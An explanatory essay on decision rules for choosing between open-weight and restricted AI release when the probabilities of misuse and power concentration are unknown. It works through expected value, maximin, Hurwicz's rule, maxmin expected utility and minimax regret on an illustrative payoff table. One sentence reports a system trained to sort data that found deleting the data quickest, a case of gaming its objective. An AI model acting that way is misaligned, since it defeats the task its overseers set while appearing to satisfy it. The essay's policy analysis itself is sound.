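# Decision rules for weighing AI misuse against concentrated power when probabilities are unknown

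## The choice between open and restricted AI when probabilities are missing

A company that has trained a powerful AI model must decide who can use it. It can release the model with open weights, which means publishing the numerical parameters that training produces so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Or the company can restrict access by keeping the weights private and letting only users it selects or monitors send requests to the model. Governments must also decide whether to permit, fund or forbid either practice.

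Misuse risk is the danger that individuals, groups or states outside the developer will use AI to cause serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Power-concentration risk is the danger that those who control advanced AI will use it to gain or keep unaccountable power. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a few people with a huge AI workforce might seize existing institutions, or grow so rich that the institutions no longer matter. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases that severely disempower most people in the world for a long time.

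The standard way to weigh such dangers is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and picking the option with the highest total. But many participants in the debate think no trustworthy probabilities exist. Decision theorists, lawyers and policy analysts have developed several alternatives. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each scenario, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Precautionary principles permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it. Robust decision-making, a method from the RAND Corporation, uses computers to test policies across many possible futures and find where they fail.

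### Why one policy can lower one risk and raise the other

A developer that restricts access to its model can refuse requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public it can do neither, which helps attackers but also helps anyone who fears the developer. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do.

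The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the dilemma a more general form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it also concentrates the market. Open models spread power and help society to withstand ordinary harms, at the price of possibly releasing a superintelligence that nobody can control. (They come down on the side of resilience.)

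The conflict became very public in July 2026 after the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A letter that Microsoft (2026) signed argued that open weights can strengthen competition and reduce risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies and quoted their warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its own business. It replied that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. That reply leaves open the hard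 case of a model so useful that people do not want only a few actors to control it, but also capable enough to help an attacker.

Even the direction of the effects is debatable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that the guardrails on closed models can stop defenders from using them to find and patch security holes, so restriction may also remove some protection against misuse. There are also more than two options. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on context. Staged access would give a capability to defenders or vetted users first, and to others later if tests and experience allow. But two options are enough to show how the missing probabilities affect the decision.

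### Risk and the kinds of uncertainty

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) distinguishes four situations that decision-makers can face. Under risk, they can identify the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them, as when an activity kills one participant in 100,000. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, they can identify the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. Under bounded uncertainty, they know only that a probability falls within a range, such as a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. This is close to risk when the range is narrow, such as 1.99% to 2%, and close to pure Knightian uncertainty when it is wide, such as 1% to 99%. Under ignorance, they cannot even describe what might go wrong.

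Deep uncertainty is a broader term for any situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of how things work, or the value of the outcomes. The dispute over open weights involves all three. Some participants would reject any probability assigned to misuse, some disagree about whether openness helps attackers more than defenders, and some would give up a good deal of safety to spread power more widely.

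Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, since they can usually defend at least a range of probabilities. But he also asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing.

### A worked example

The numbers in the table below are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Each column is a state of the world, one way things might turn out that the decision-maker cannot choose. Each entry is a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is if the decision-maker picks the option in that row and the state in that column occurs.

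| Option | Calm | Misuse | Abuse by those in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Restricted access | 70 | 60 | 10 |

In the calm state, nobody attempts serious harm, and open release does better because more people can use and improve the model. In the misuse state, capable attackers are active. Open release gives them a tool that nobody can take back, while a developer that restricts access can keep most of them out. In the third state, the people who control advanced AI try to use it against everyone else. Under restricted access, they face few rivals with comparable tools, which is why the value there is 10.

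Let p be the probability of misuse and q the probability of abuse, so that calm has probability 1 − p − q. The expected values are:

- Open release: 100(1 − p − q) + 0p + 80q = 100 − 100p − 20q
- Restricted access: 70(1 − p − q) + 60p + 10q = 70 − 10p − 60q

Open release has the higher expected value when 100 − 100p − 20q is greater than 70 − 10p − 60q, which simplifies to 9p < 3 + 4q. The break-even line is 9p = 3 + 4q.

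Suppose two officials agree on every payoff and on a 40% probability that attackers will misuse the AI, but make different guesses about the probability that whoever ends up in control will abuse their power. One official puts the probability of abuse at 10%. Open release then scores 58 and restricted access scores 60, so she restricts access. Her colleague puts it at 30%, which gives open release 54 and restricted access 48, and so chooses open release.

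Bounds on the probabilities can sometimes settle the choice. If everyone accepts that p is below one third, open release is better for any value of q. If everyone accepts that p is above 7/13, about 54%, restricted access is better, because the remaining probability of abuse is too small to change the result. Between those values the answer depends on q. Sunstein describes the same technique, breakeven analysis, using a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule deserves adoption even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall. But the technique can't settle the choice when the range straddles the breakeven point.

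One old remedy is to treat all the states as equally likely because there is no reason to favour any of them. With a probability of one third each, open release scores 60 and restricted access about 47. If misuse is split into biological and cyber misuse, each with the same payoffs as before, the four states get a quarter each, and open release scores 45 and restricted access 50. The ranking reverses although only the division of states has changed, which supports Sunstein's complaint that the principle is arbitrary.

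### Whether anyone can supply the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examined how a forecaster might convince a sceptic of an estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction. One way is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of drivers in the same city. Candidates for AI extinction include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but none of them helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a model. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on technology and governance, for which no comparable model exists.

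That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The same people might answer differently now, nearly four years later, but newer estimates would need the same kind of support.

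A forecaster's good record on everyday questions does little to show whether to trust their forecasts of the rare dangers that matter here. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so grossly overstates rare dangers. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

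The law professor Matthew Tokson rejects the premise that history offers no guide. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, breaks extinction into component events: people develop supercapable AI, they fail to align it with human goals, and it displaces a less capable species. Each has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, found that deleting the data was quickest. Other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems. Multiply the estimates for the components, Tokson argues, and the result is an estimate for the whole. (He also holds that catastrophic uncertainty of this sort favours maximin.)

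His precedents are good evidence that each step can happen, so the risk should not be treated as zero. They are weaker evidence for numerical estimates. A sorting program that deleted its data does not show what share of future systems will go wrong, or how badly. Multiplying the probabilities is also difficult, because each must be the probability of that step given the steps before it, and errors compound. If each of three components could lie anywhere between 1% and 100%, the product could lie anywhere between one in a million and certainty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, Bates used a similar calculation to estimate a probability of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that an average misleads when the components are uncertain across several orders of magnitude.

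Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects the idea of missing probabilities. He calls deep uncertainty, the inability to give numerical probabilities, incoherent for practical policymaking. He argues that officials cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice, and that every choice is an implicit bet on how things will turn out. In his view, it is therefore better to state the odds openly and improve them. The economist Milton Friedman had similarly argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

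Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this doesn't show the dogs have objective probabilities to go on. In the worked example, an official who restricts access shows at most that she acts as if 9p were greater than 3 + 4q, a condition that infinitely many pairs of p and q satisfy. Even that inference holds only if she was maximising expected value with those payoffs, since someone following another rule could make the same choice with no probabilities in mind. Phillips-Robins is right that officials must act, but it doesn't follow that their choices provide probabilities worth using in a calculation.

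He does not want officials to rely on the numbers alone in any case. One reason is that some distributions have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than on a bell curve. If a doubling of carbon dioxide is estimated to have a 5% chance of warming the planet by more than five degrees, a bell curve gives little chance of passing six degrees, but a fat-tailed distribution gives a greater than 1% chance of passing ten. A single payoff for misuse also fails to show how bad the extreme outcomes could be. If the payoff for open release in that column were −1,000 instead of 0, with q at zero and everything else unchanged, the break-even probability of misuse would drop from one third to under 3%.

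Most of this dispute is about the probability of extinction, which is neither p nor q. Misuse has closer precedents, since people attack computer networks every day and terrorists have tried to make biological weapons, although never with the help of the models now in question. Forecasts of concentrated power are scarcer. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, maps the routes by which AI could centralise power but explicitly offers no forecast of them. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the further problem that a forecast of AI catastrophe already includes some assumption about what people will do to prevent it, whereas a policymaker needs to know what difference the policy makes. In the table, that difference belongs in the payoffs, and a single headline probability cannot be used as p.

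Better forecasts would not resolve all of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they name restrictions on open releases as a burdensome policy that needs justification on other grounds. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a massive part of existing law. Another reader of their essay objected that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their view that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions is a claim about political legitimacy, which no estimate of p or q could establish or refute.

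### Harms that nobody has listed

The analysis so far assumes that the table's columns cover every relevant event. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI poses a problem beyond Knightian uncertainty, because analysts cannot list all the relevant events. A regulator worried that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage looks like and lacks only its frequency. With AI, there are some harms that nobody has thought of yet. Assigning probabilities that add up to one across calm, misuse and abuse would leave no probability for those harms.

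Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. They propose deliberately moving events from the last group into the second. One team writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate community of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The team then publishes the scenario with the revised estimates, and the cycle starts again. They model this on a United States terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium.

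The insurers in that exercise had to estimate only losses. *Dark Speculation* also calls for probabilities, and the underwriters have no reference class for estimating them. Detail helps them estimate the size of a harm more than its likelihood. The procedure can still add a missing column to the table, which is useful under any decision rule, but Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that it eliminates the underlying ambiguity.

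### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The evidence on how to choose without probabilities comes from several kinds of work. Theorists can prove which rules satisfy which requirements of consistent choice and show exactly where two rules give different answers for the same payoffs, but they have to take the payoffs as given. Lawyers and philosophers study questions the payoffs leave out, such as how serious and credible a threat must be to justify action, and who must prove what. Modellers can run a policy through thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails, but only among futures their model can generate. Advocates defend particular payoffs in print, often with a commercial or political stake in the answer. Releases and official policies show what developers and governments did under pressure from competitors and deadlines. They are poor evidence of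 the rule behind a decision unless the decision-makers also published their reasons, since several rules can lead to the same release.

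## Theory of choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin compares only the worst payoff in each row of the worked example's table. The worst payoff for open release is 0, in the misuse state, and the worst for restricted access is 10, when those in control abuse their power. Since 10 is higher, maximin selects restricted access, without any need to estimate p or q.

Suppose another official accepts every number in the table except the 10, which she changes to −10. She thinks a society can eventually rebuild after even a terrible attack, while a tyranny that controls advanced AI might never end. Open release now has the better worst outcome, so she chooses it by the same rule.

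### What a user of maximin has to know

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give its standard form. Let C be the set of options, S the set of states, and w(c, s) the payoff of option c in state s. The maximin choice solves

max over c in C of [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ]

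The inner minimum is the worst payoff of each option, and the outer maximum picks the best of those. (Wald worked with losses instead of payoffs, so his version is called minimax. It is a different rule from minimax regret.)

Before applying this or any other rule, decision theorists discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither option in the table dominates the other, because open release is better in the calm and abuse states and restricted access is better in the misuse state. According to Dominitz and Manski, nearly all theorists agree on discarding dominated options, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest.

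Maximin requires little information. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who knows only a lower and an upper bound on the payoff of each of two treatments. Under maximin she picks the treatment with the higher lower bound. The upper bounds don't affect her choice, and neither does the size of the gap between the lower bounds. In the table, open release could score 1,000 in the calm state, or restricted access could score 0.1 under abuse instead of 10, and maximin would still select restricted access.

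People who follow maximin therefore don't need to agree on probabilities, or even on most of the payoffs. They only need to agree on whether the worst that could follow from open release is worse than the worst that could follow from restricted access. That question is much narrower than the original one, but it may also be the hardest part of the dispute. It requires comparing mass deaths with the lasting loss of political freedom, and maximin doesn't provide a way to do that.

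Decision-makers also need to agree on the list of states. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen option can vary markedly with the list, even if the options, payoffs and rule stay the same. Suppose someone adds a column in which a hostile government steals a restricted model and defenders elsewhere have nothing comparable. If restricted access scores −5 in that column and open release scores 0, open release wins under maximin, however improbable the theft. Anyone who can think of a sufficiently bad new outcome for the chosen option can reverse the decision. Dominitz and Manski want the list to be realistic, which means including possibilities that the evidence supports and excluding those it rules out. But they admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "realistic".

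Relabelling the existing states, on the other hand, does not change maximin's ranking. Splitting misuse into biological and cyber misuse reversed the ranking when every state got an equal probability, but under maximin the worst payoffs are still 0 and 10 after the split.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin an influential defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, and argued that they would judge each arrangement by its worst position. But he called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and did not recommend it for every decision. As Sunstein sets out, Rawls thought it plausible under three conditions, which count most in combination:

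- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

(The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later based a precautionary principle on these conditions.)

The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to defend for AI release, since nobody has well-supported point estimates of p and q. But rough bounds, such as agreement that p is below one third, can settle the choice without maximin. So the condition holds only if officials can't agree on bounds tight enough to settle the choice.

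Indifference to further gains is much harder to defend. Maximin guarantees a minimum of 10 here, so an official who met the condition would hardly mind whether the world ended up at 10 or at 100. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Restricted access keeps some of those gains because it is not a ban, so it still scores 70 in the calm state. It gives up the most in the abuse column, where it scores 10 and open release scores 80. Rawls's condition makes sense when the forgone gains are luxuries, but those 70 points represent protection against tyranny.

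The last condition is that the alternatives could end intolerably. Open release could if attackers use the model to kill a great many people, and so could restricted access if a few people use the model to take power permanently. Rawls's chooser gives up possible gains in return for a minimum she can live with. If the 10 in the table stands for permanent tyranny, she can't secure such a minimum, and the condition counts against whichever option she picks. Sunstein likens Rawls's cases to a "negative freeroll", a gamble in which one can lose but can't really win. Neither option here fits that description, since each protects against a danger that the other makes worse.

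A table would meet all three conditions if, for example, restricted access scored 95 in the calm state, 90 under misuse and 85 under abuse, while open release kept its payoffs of 100, 0 and 80. An official with no idea of the probabilities could then restrict access, giving up five points in the calm state to avoid a catastrophe under misuse. Few people would object to that choice, but most could make it without a decision rule.

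### Objections from triviality and risk aversion

Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. The first, which he finds weakest, is that the argument for maximin is trivial. Of course people should pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Sunstein replies that real policy disputes rarely look like this, because removing a danger usually imposes large burdens or creates new risks. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk, for instance, might mean ordering people to stay at home day after day. So anyone who wants to use maximin in a real dispute has to drop the condition that the chooser cares little for gains, and then show that the rule makes sense even when it imposes large burdens.

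Economists doubted maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, you have to turn down the Chicago job, however unlikely the crash and however much you want the job. By the same logic, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

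Harsanyi thought the underlying fault was a violation of continuity. As the probability of a bad event shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it stays the same. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Wherever the two rules recommend policies with very different consequences, he held, maximin is the one that turns out to be unreasonable. (Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment as Rawls, choosing social rules without knowing one's own position, before Rawls did. He concluded that people should maximise expected utility.)

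The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave also criticised Rawls's use of the rule. Musgrave objected that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, meaning that they would not accept a lower guaranteed minimum for any possible gain. He thought people might well make that trade even when the stakes were great.

Sunstein replies that maximin doesn't assume infinite risk aversion, because by stipulation nobody knows the probabilities. Unlike Harsanyi's traveller, who knows that plane crashes are very rare, an official facing Knightian uncertainty doesn't know whether the worst case is rare, so her caution doesn't show that she would turn down a good bet at known odds. Sunstein concedes that the objection can hold when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still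 require them to eliminate the risk at enormous cost.

This answers Harsanyi's plane example, but a version of his objection still applies. Suppose open release scored one million in the calm state instead of 100. Maximin would still favour restricted access, because its worst outcome scores 10 and open release's scores 0. If q is zero, restricted access has the higher expected value only when misuse is more than 99.99% likely. An official could distrust every published forecast of misuse and still be confident that p is lower than that. So when the possible gains are large enough, maximin can look unreasonable even to someone who won't assign a probability to misuse.

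### Objections that uncertainty is unreal or rare

Friedman's claim that people act as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event would make maximin unnecessary, because maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. Sunstein replies with the example of an urn that holds blue and green balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person's decision to draw a ball for a $1,000 stake doesn't reveal that proportion. Sunstein also cites the political theorist Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could, if pressed, name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would consider acting on it.

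Sunstein largely accepts the objection he takes most seriously, that regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty. He answers that such exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

Maximin is therefore appropriate in only a few cases. An official who believes that the probability of misuse is somewhere between 10% and 60% is very uncertain, but she isn't completely ignorant. If she follows maximin, she ignores that range when she decides.

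### How bad the worst case is and what it costs to avoid

Sunstein thinks decision theory has neither proved nor ruled out maximin. He suggests that officials considering it should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following the rule. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

Sunstein illustrates this with two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin favours the first. That may well be right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but it makes little sense if people hardly care about the difference and 15 is much better than 10. Similarly, maximin favours banning a new technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, though most governments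 could easily absorb the loss. Where two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has a far better upside, he thinks officials might use maximax, choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

In the table, the worst outcome of restricted access is only 10 points better than that of open release, and choosing restricted access gives up 30 points in the calm state and 70 in the abuse state. Maximin therefore looks unattractive, and an official who saw 0 and 10 as roughly equal disasters could use maximax and choose open release for its best payoff of 100. But suppose the payoff for open release under misuse were −1,000, perhaps because the model could help someone start a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity. Restricted access would still give up the same 30 and 70 points, but its worst outcome would be 1,010 points better than that of open release. Sunstein finds maximin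 most attractive in cases like this.

Officials need more information to answer these questions than to apply maximin. Maximin requires only a ranking of the two worst outcomes, while Sunstein's test requires at least a rough idea of how far apart the outcomes are. He acknowledges that this isn't always possible. For example, it may be hard to compare the losses from a pandemic with the losses from huge spending to control it. People who struggle to decide whether tyranny is worse than mass death will find it even harder to say how much worse it is.

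Another problem is that there may be many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and an equal number of less-than-catastrophic hazards that may have a 90% chance of occurring. If the society follows maximin, it may spend so much on the potential catastrophes that it has nothing left for extremely bad outcomes that are almost certain.

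Sunstein finds some support for a compromise in research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people want goods and services to be distributed. Most people preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, rather than simply maximise the average or the position of the worst off. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat precautions in a similar way. For AI release, the difficulty is where to set the minimum. If officials require every payoff to be at least 5, restricted access passes and open release fails. If they require at least 20, both fail, and the minimum gives no guidance.

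Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is good advice when the danger lies mostly on one side, but it is much less helpful when a precaution against attackers also gives more power to the people who control the model.

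### Hurwicz's weighting of the best and worst outcomes

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. In February 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule for people who can't assign probabilities, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes it in detail. The decision-maker picks a weight between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, gives the remaining weight to the best, and scores each option by the weighted average of the two.

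With a weight of h on the worst outcome, the scores are:

- Open release: 0h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 100h
- Restricted access: 10h + 70(1 − h) = 70 − 60h

The two options score equally when h is 0.75. Open release scores higher below that weight, and restricted access scores higher above it. A weight of 1 gives maximin and a weight of 0 gives maximax, so with the original table, an official has to be quite pessimistic before she restricts access. If the worst payoff of restricted access is −10 instead of 10, its score becomes 70 − 80h, and open release scores higher at every possible weight.

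The weight h expresses how cautious an official wants to be. If she sets it at 0.8, she isn't saying that the worst outcome has an 80% chance of happening. Evidence about AI therefore can't show that her weight is wrong, and two officials may set different weights even if they agree on all the facts.

Hurwicz's rule also ignores every payoff between a policy's best and worst. Open release scores 80 under abuse and restricted access scores 60 under misuse, and changing either number to 1 or 99 would not affect the rule's result. But these scores reflect the main argument for each policy. Supporters of open weights say openness keeps society in reasonable shape when powerful people try to abuse AI, and supporters of restriction say restriction does the same when attackers try to misuse it. Neither Hurwicz's rule nor maximin takes these claims into account.

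It would be natural to look for a better rule that still does without probabilities. But Hurwicz showed that a few plausible assumptions about complete ignorance force a decision-maker to consider only the extremes. He later published a tidier version with Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, the central idea is that no prior information gives any state a distinguished position. The assumptions are roughly that:

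- preferences are consistent,
- an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall,
- it doesn't matter which state carries which payoff, and
- merging two states makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them.

Three invented options illustrate the argument. Option X has a payoff of 0 in the calm state, 0 under misuse and 100 under abuse. Option Y has payoffs of 100, 100 and 0 in the same states. Each option has the same payoff in the calm state as under misuse, so those two states can be merged. X then has payoffs of 0 and 100, and Y has payoffs of 100 and 0. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so X and Y are equally good. Option Z has payoffs of 0, 100 and 100 in the original three states. These are Y's three original payoffs in a different order, so Z is as good as Y, and therefore as good as X.

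In ascending order, the payoffs of open release are 0, 80 and 100. Ordered this way, open release is at least as good as X in every state, and Z is at least as good as open release. Since X and Z are equally good, open release must be as good as both. The same would be true if the 80 were any other number from 0 to 100.

This result is hard to accept because Z dominates X. Z is better under misuse and no worse in any other state, yet the assumptions imply that a decision-maker should be indifferent between the two. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that a slightly stronger requirement, that an option which is never worse and sometimes better must be strictly preferred, contradicts the other assumptions. A reader commenting on the post concluded that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way of weighting the middle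 cases.

One response is to deny that we know nothing about the probabilities. Anyone who thinks that either AI misuse or abuse of concentrated power is at least somewhat more likely than the other already rejects the assumption that it doesn't matter which payoff goes with which state.

### The worst expected value over a range of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a decision-maker who can't name a single probability for each state but can name a set of probabilities that she considers possible. She calculates each option's expected value for every member of the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

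Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. A second contains 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single set of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the other urn are black, but she also seems to think that fewer than half are red, because she prefers the known urn when betting on red too.

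Her choices make sense if she considers a range of proportions. Suppose she thinks anywhere from 30% to 70% of the balls in the unknown urn could be black. The lowest expected value of a bet on that urn is then $30, whichever colour she picks, while a bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50.

To apply the rule to AI release, suppose an official thinks that p and q could each be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Both options have their lowest expected value when p and q are both 0.4:

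- Open release: 100 − 100(0.4) − 20(0.4) = 52
- Restricted access: 70 − 10(0.4) − 60(0.4) = 42

She chooses open release. Her colleague thinks that p could be as high as 0.6 but that q is at most 0.3. For him, the lowest expected value is 34 under open release and 46 under restricted access, so he chooses restricted access.

This rule uses all six payoffs, unlike maximin and Hurwicz's rule. It matches maximising expected value when the set contains only one pair of probabilities, and matches maximin when the set contains every possible pair. It also gives a sensible answer in Harsanyi's plane example. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 40 and death minus one million, and the traveller is sure that the chance of a crash is at most one in 100,000. The lowest expected value of taking the Chicago job is about 90, which is more than the New York job's 40, so the traveller can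 get on the plane.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if they were following this rule, and that anyone who follows the rule meets the conditions. Some of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all the options consistently. A less familiar one is that an official who prefers open release to restricted access must still prefer it when each option is combined in a lottery, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed payoff.

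Another condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options must consider a lottery between them at least as good as either, because the lottery can act as a hedge. If an official tossed a fair coin to decide between open release and restricted access, her expected payoff would be 85 in the calm state, 30 under misuse and 45 under abuse. The worst of these, 30, is higher than the worst payoff from either option alone (0 and 10). But the hedge lasts only until the coin lands. If it comes up open, the developer publishes the weights and is fully exposed to misuse. Because nobody can reverse that decision, a coin toss is an odd way to make it.

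The theorem doesn't identify the correct set of probabilities. The two officials with different ranges both satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, yet they disagree about whether to release the model. In this table, only the upper limits of their ranges matter, because both options do best in the calm state and lose value as either danger becomes more likely. With p and q at their upper limits, open release has the better worst case if 9p is less than 3 + 4q, provided the two limits add up to no more than 1. If q could be as high as 0.4, restricted access has the better worst case once the upper limit for p passes about 0.51. The officials no longer need to agree on how likely misuse and abuse are, but they still need to agree on the highest credible probability of each.

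## Theory of choosing by the largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage thought Wald's rule far too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, as Dominitz and Manski recount, he suggested measuring each option against the best choice available in the same state. The gap between the two payoffs is the option's regret. With C, S and w(c, s) defined as before, the regret of option c in state s is

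[ max over d in C of w(d, s) ] − w(c, s)

and minimax regret solves

min over c in C of [ max over s in S of (regret of c in s) ]

Applying the rule to the worked example means subtracting each entry from the highest payoff in its column (100, 60 or 80) and then comparing the largest result in each row.

| Option | Calm | Misuse | Abuse by those in control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
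| Open release | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Restricted access | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Minimax regret selects open release, whereas maximin selected restricted access. Maximin compares the two worst payoffs, 0 and 10, although they occur in different states. Regret compares the two policies within one state at a time. If attackers are active, restricting access would have raised the payoff from 0 to 60. If those in control abuse their power, open release would have raised it from 10 to 80. The second missed improvement is larger. (A "no regret" policy, one that is worth having however things turn out, is a different idea.)

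The two officials disagreed under maximin because one scored restricted access at 10 under abuse and the other at −10. They both choose open release under minimax regret, because the lower score only raises the largest regret of restricted access from 70 to 90. Other scores could still divide them. If an official doubts that open weights protect people much against a tyrant, and scores open release at 60 under abuse instead of 80, the largest regret of restricted access falls to 50 and she restricts access. That change would not have affected the choice under maximin or Hurwicz's rule.

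A drawback of choosing by the largest regret is that it requires finer measurement than maximin, which uses only a ranking of the worst outcomes. If an official keeps that ranking but considers a successful attack much worse, scoring it at −50 instead of 0, the largest regret of open release rises to 110 and the decision reverses.

### The case for staying close to the best choice

The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for two decades. His *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) favors the rule because the largest regret measures how much a decision can suffer from not knowing the true state. An option with a small largest regret is near-optimal in every state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is lowest, but that regret can still be large. Open release, for example, can fall up to 60 points short of the best available payoff on a scale from 0 to 100.

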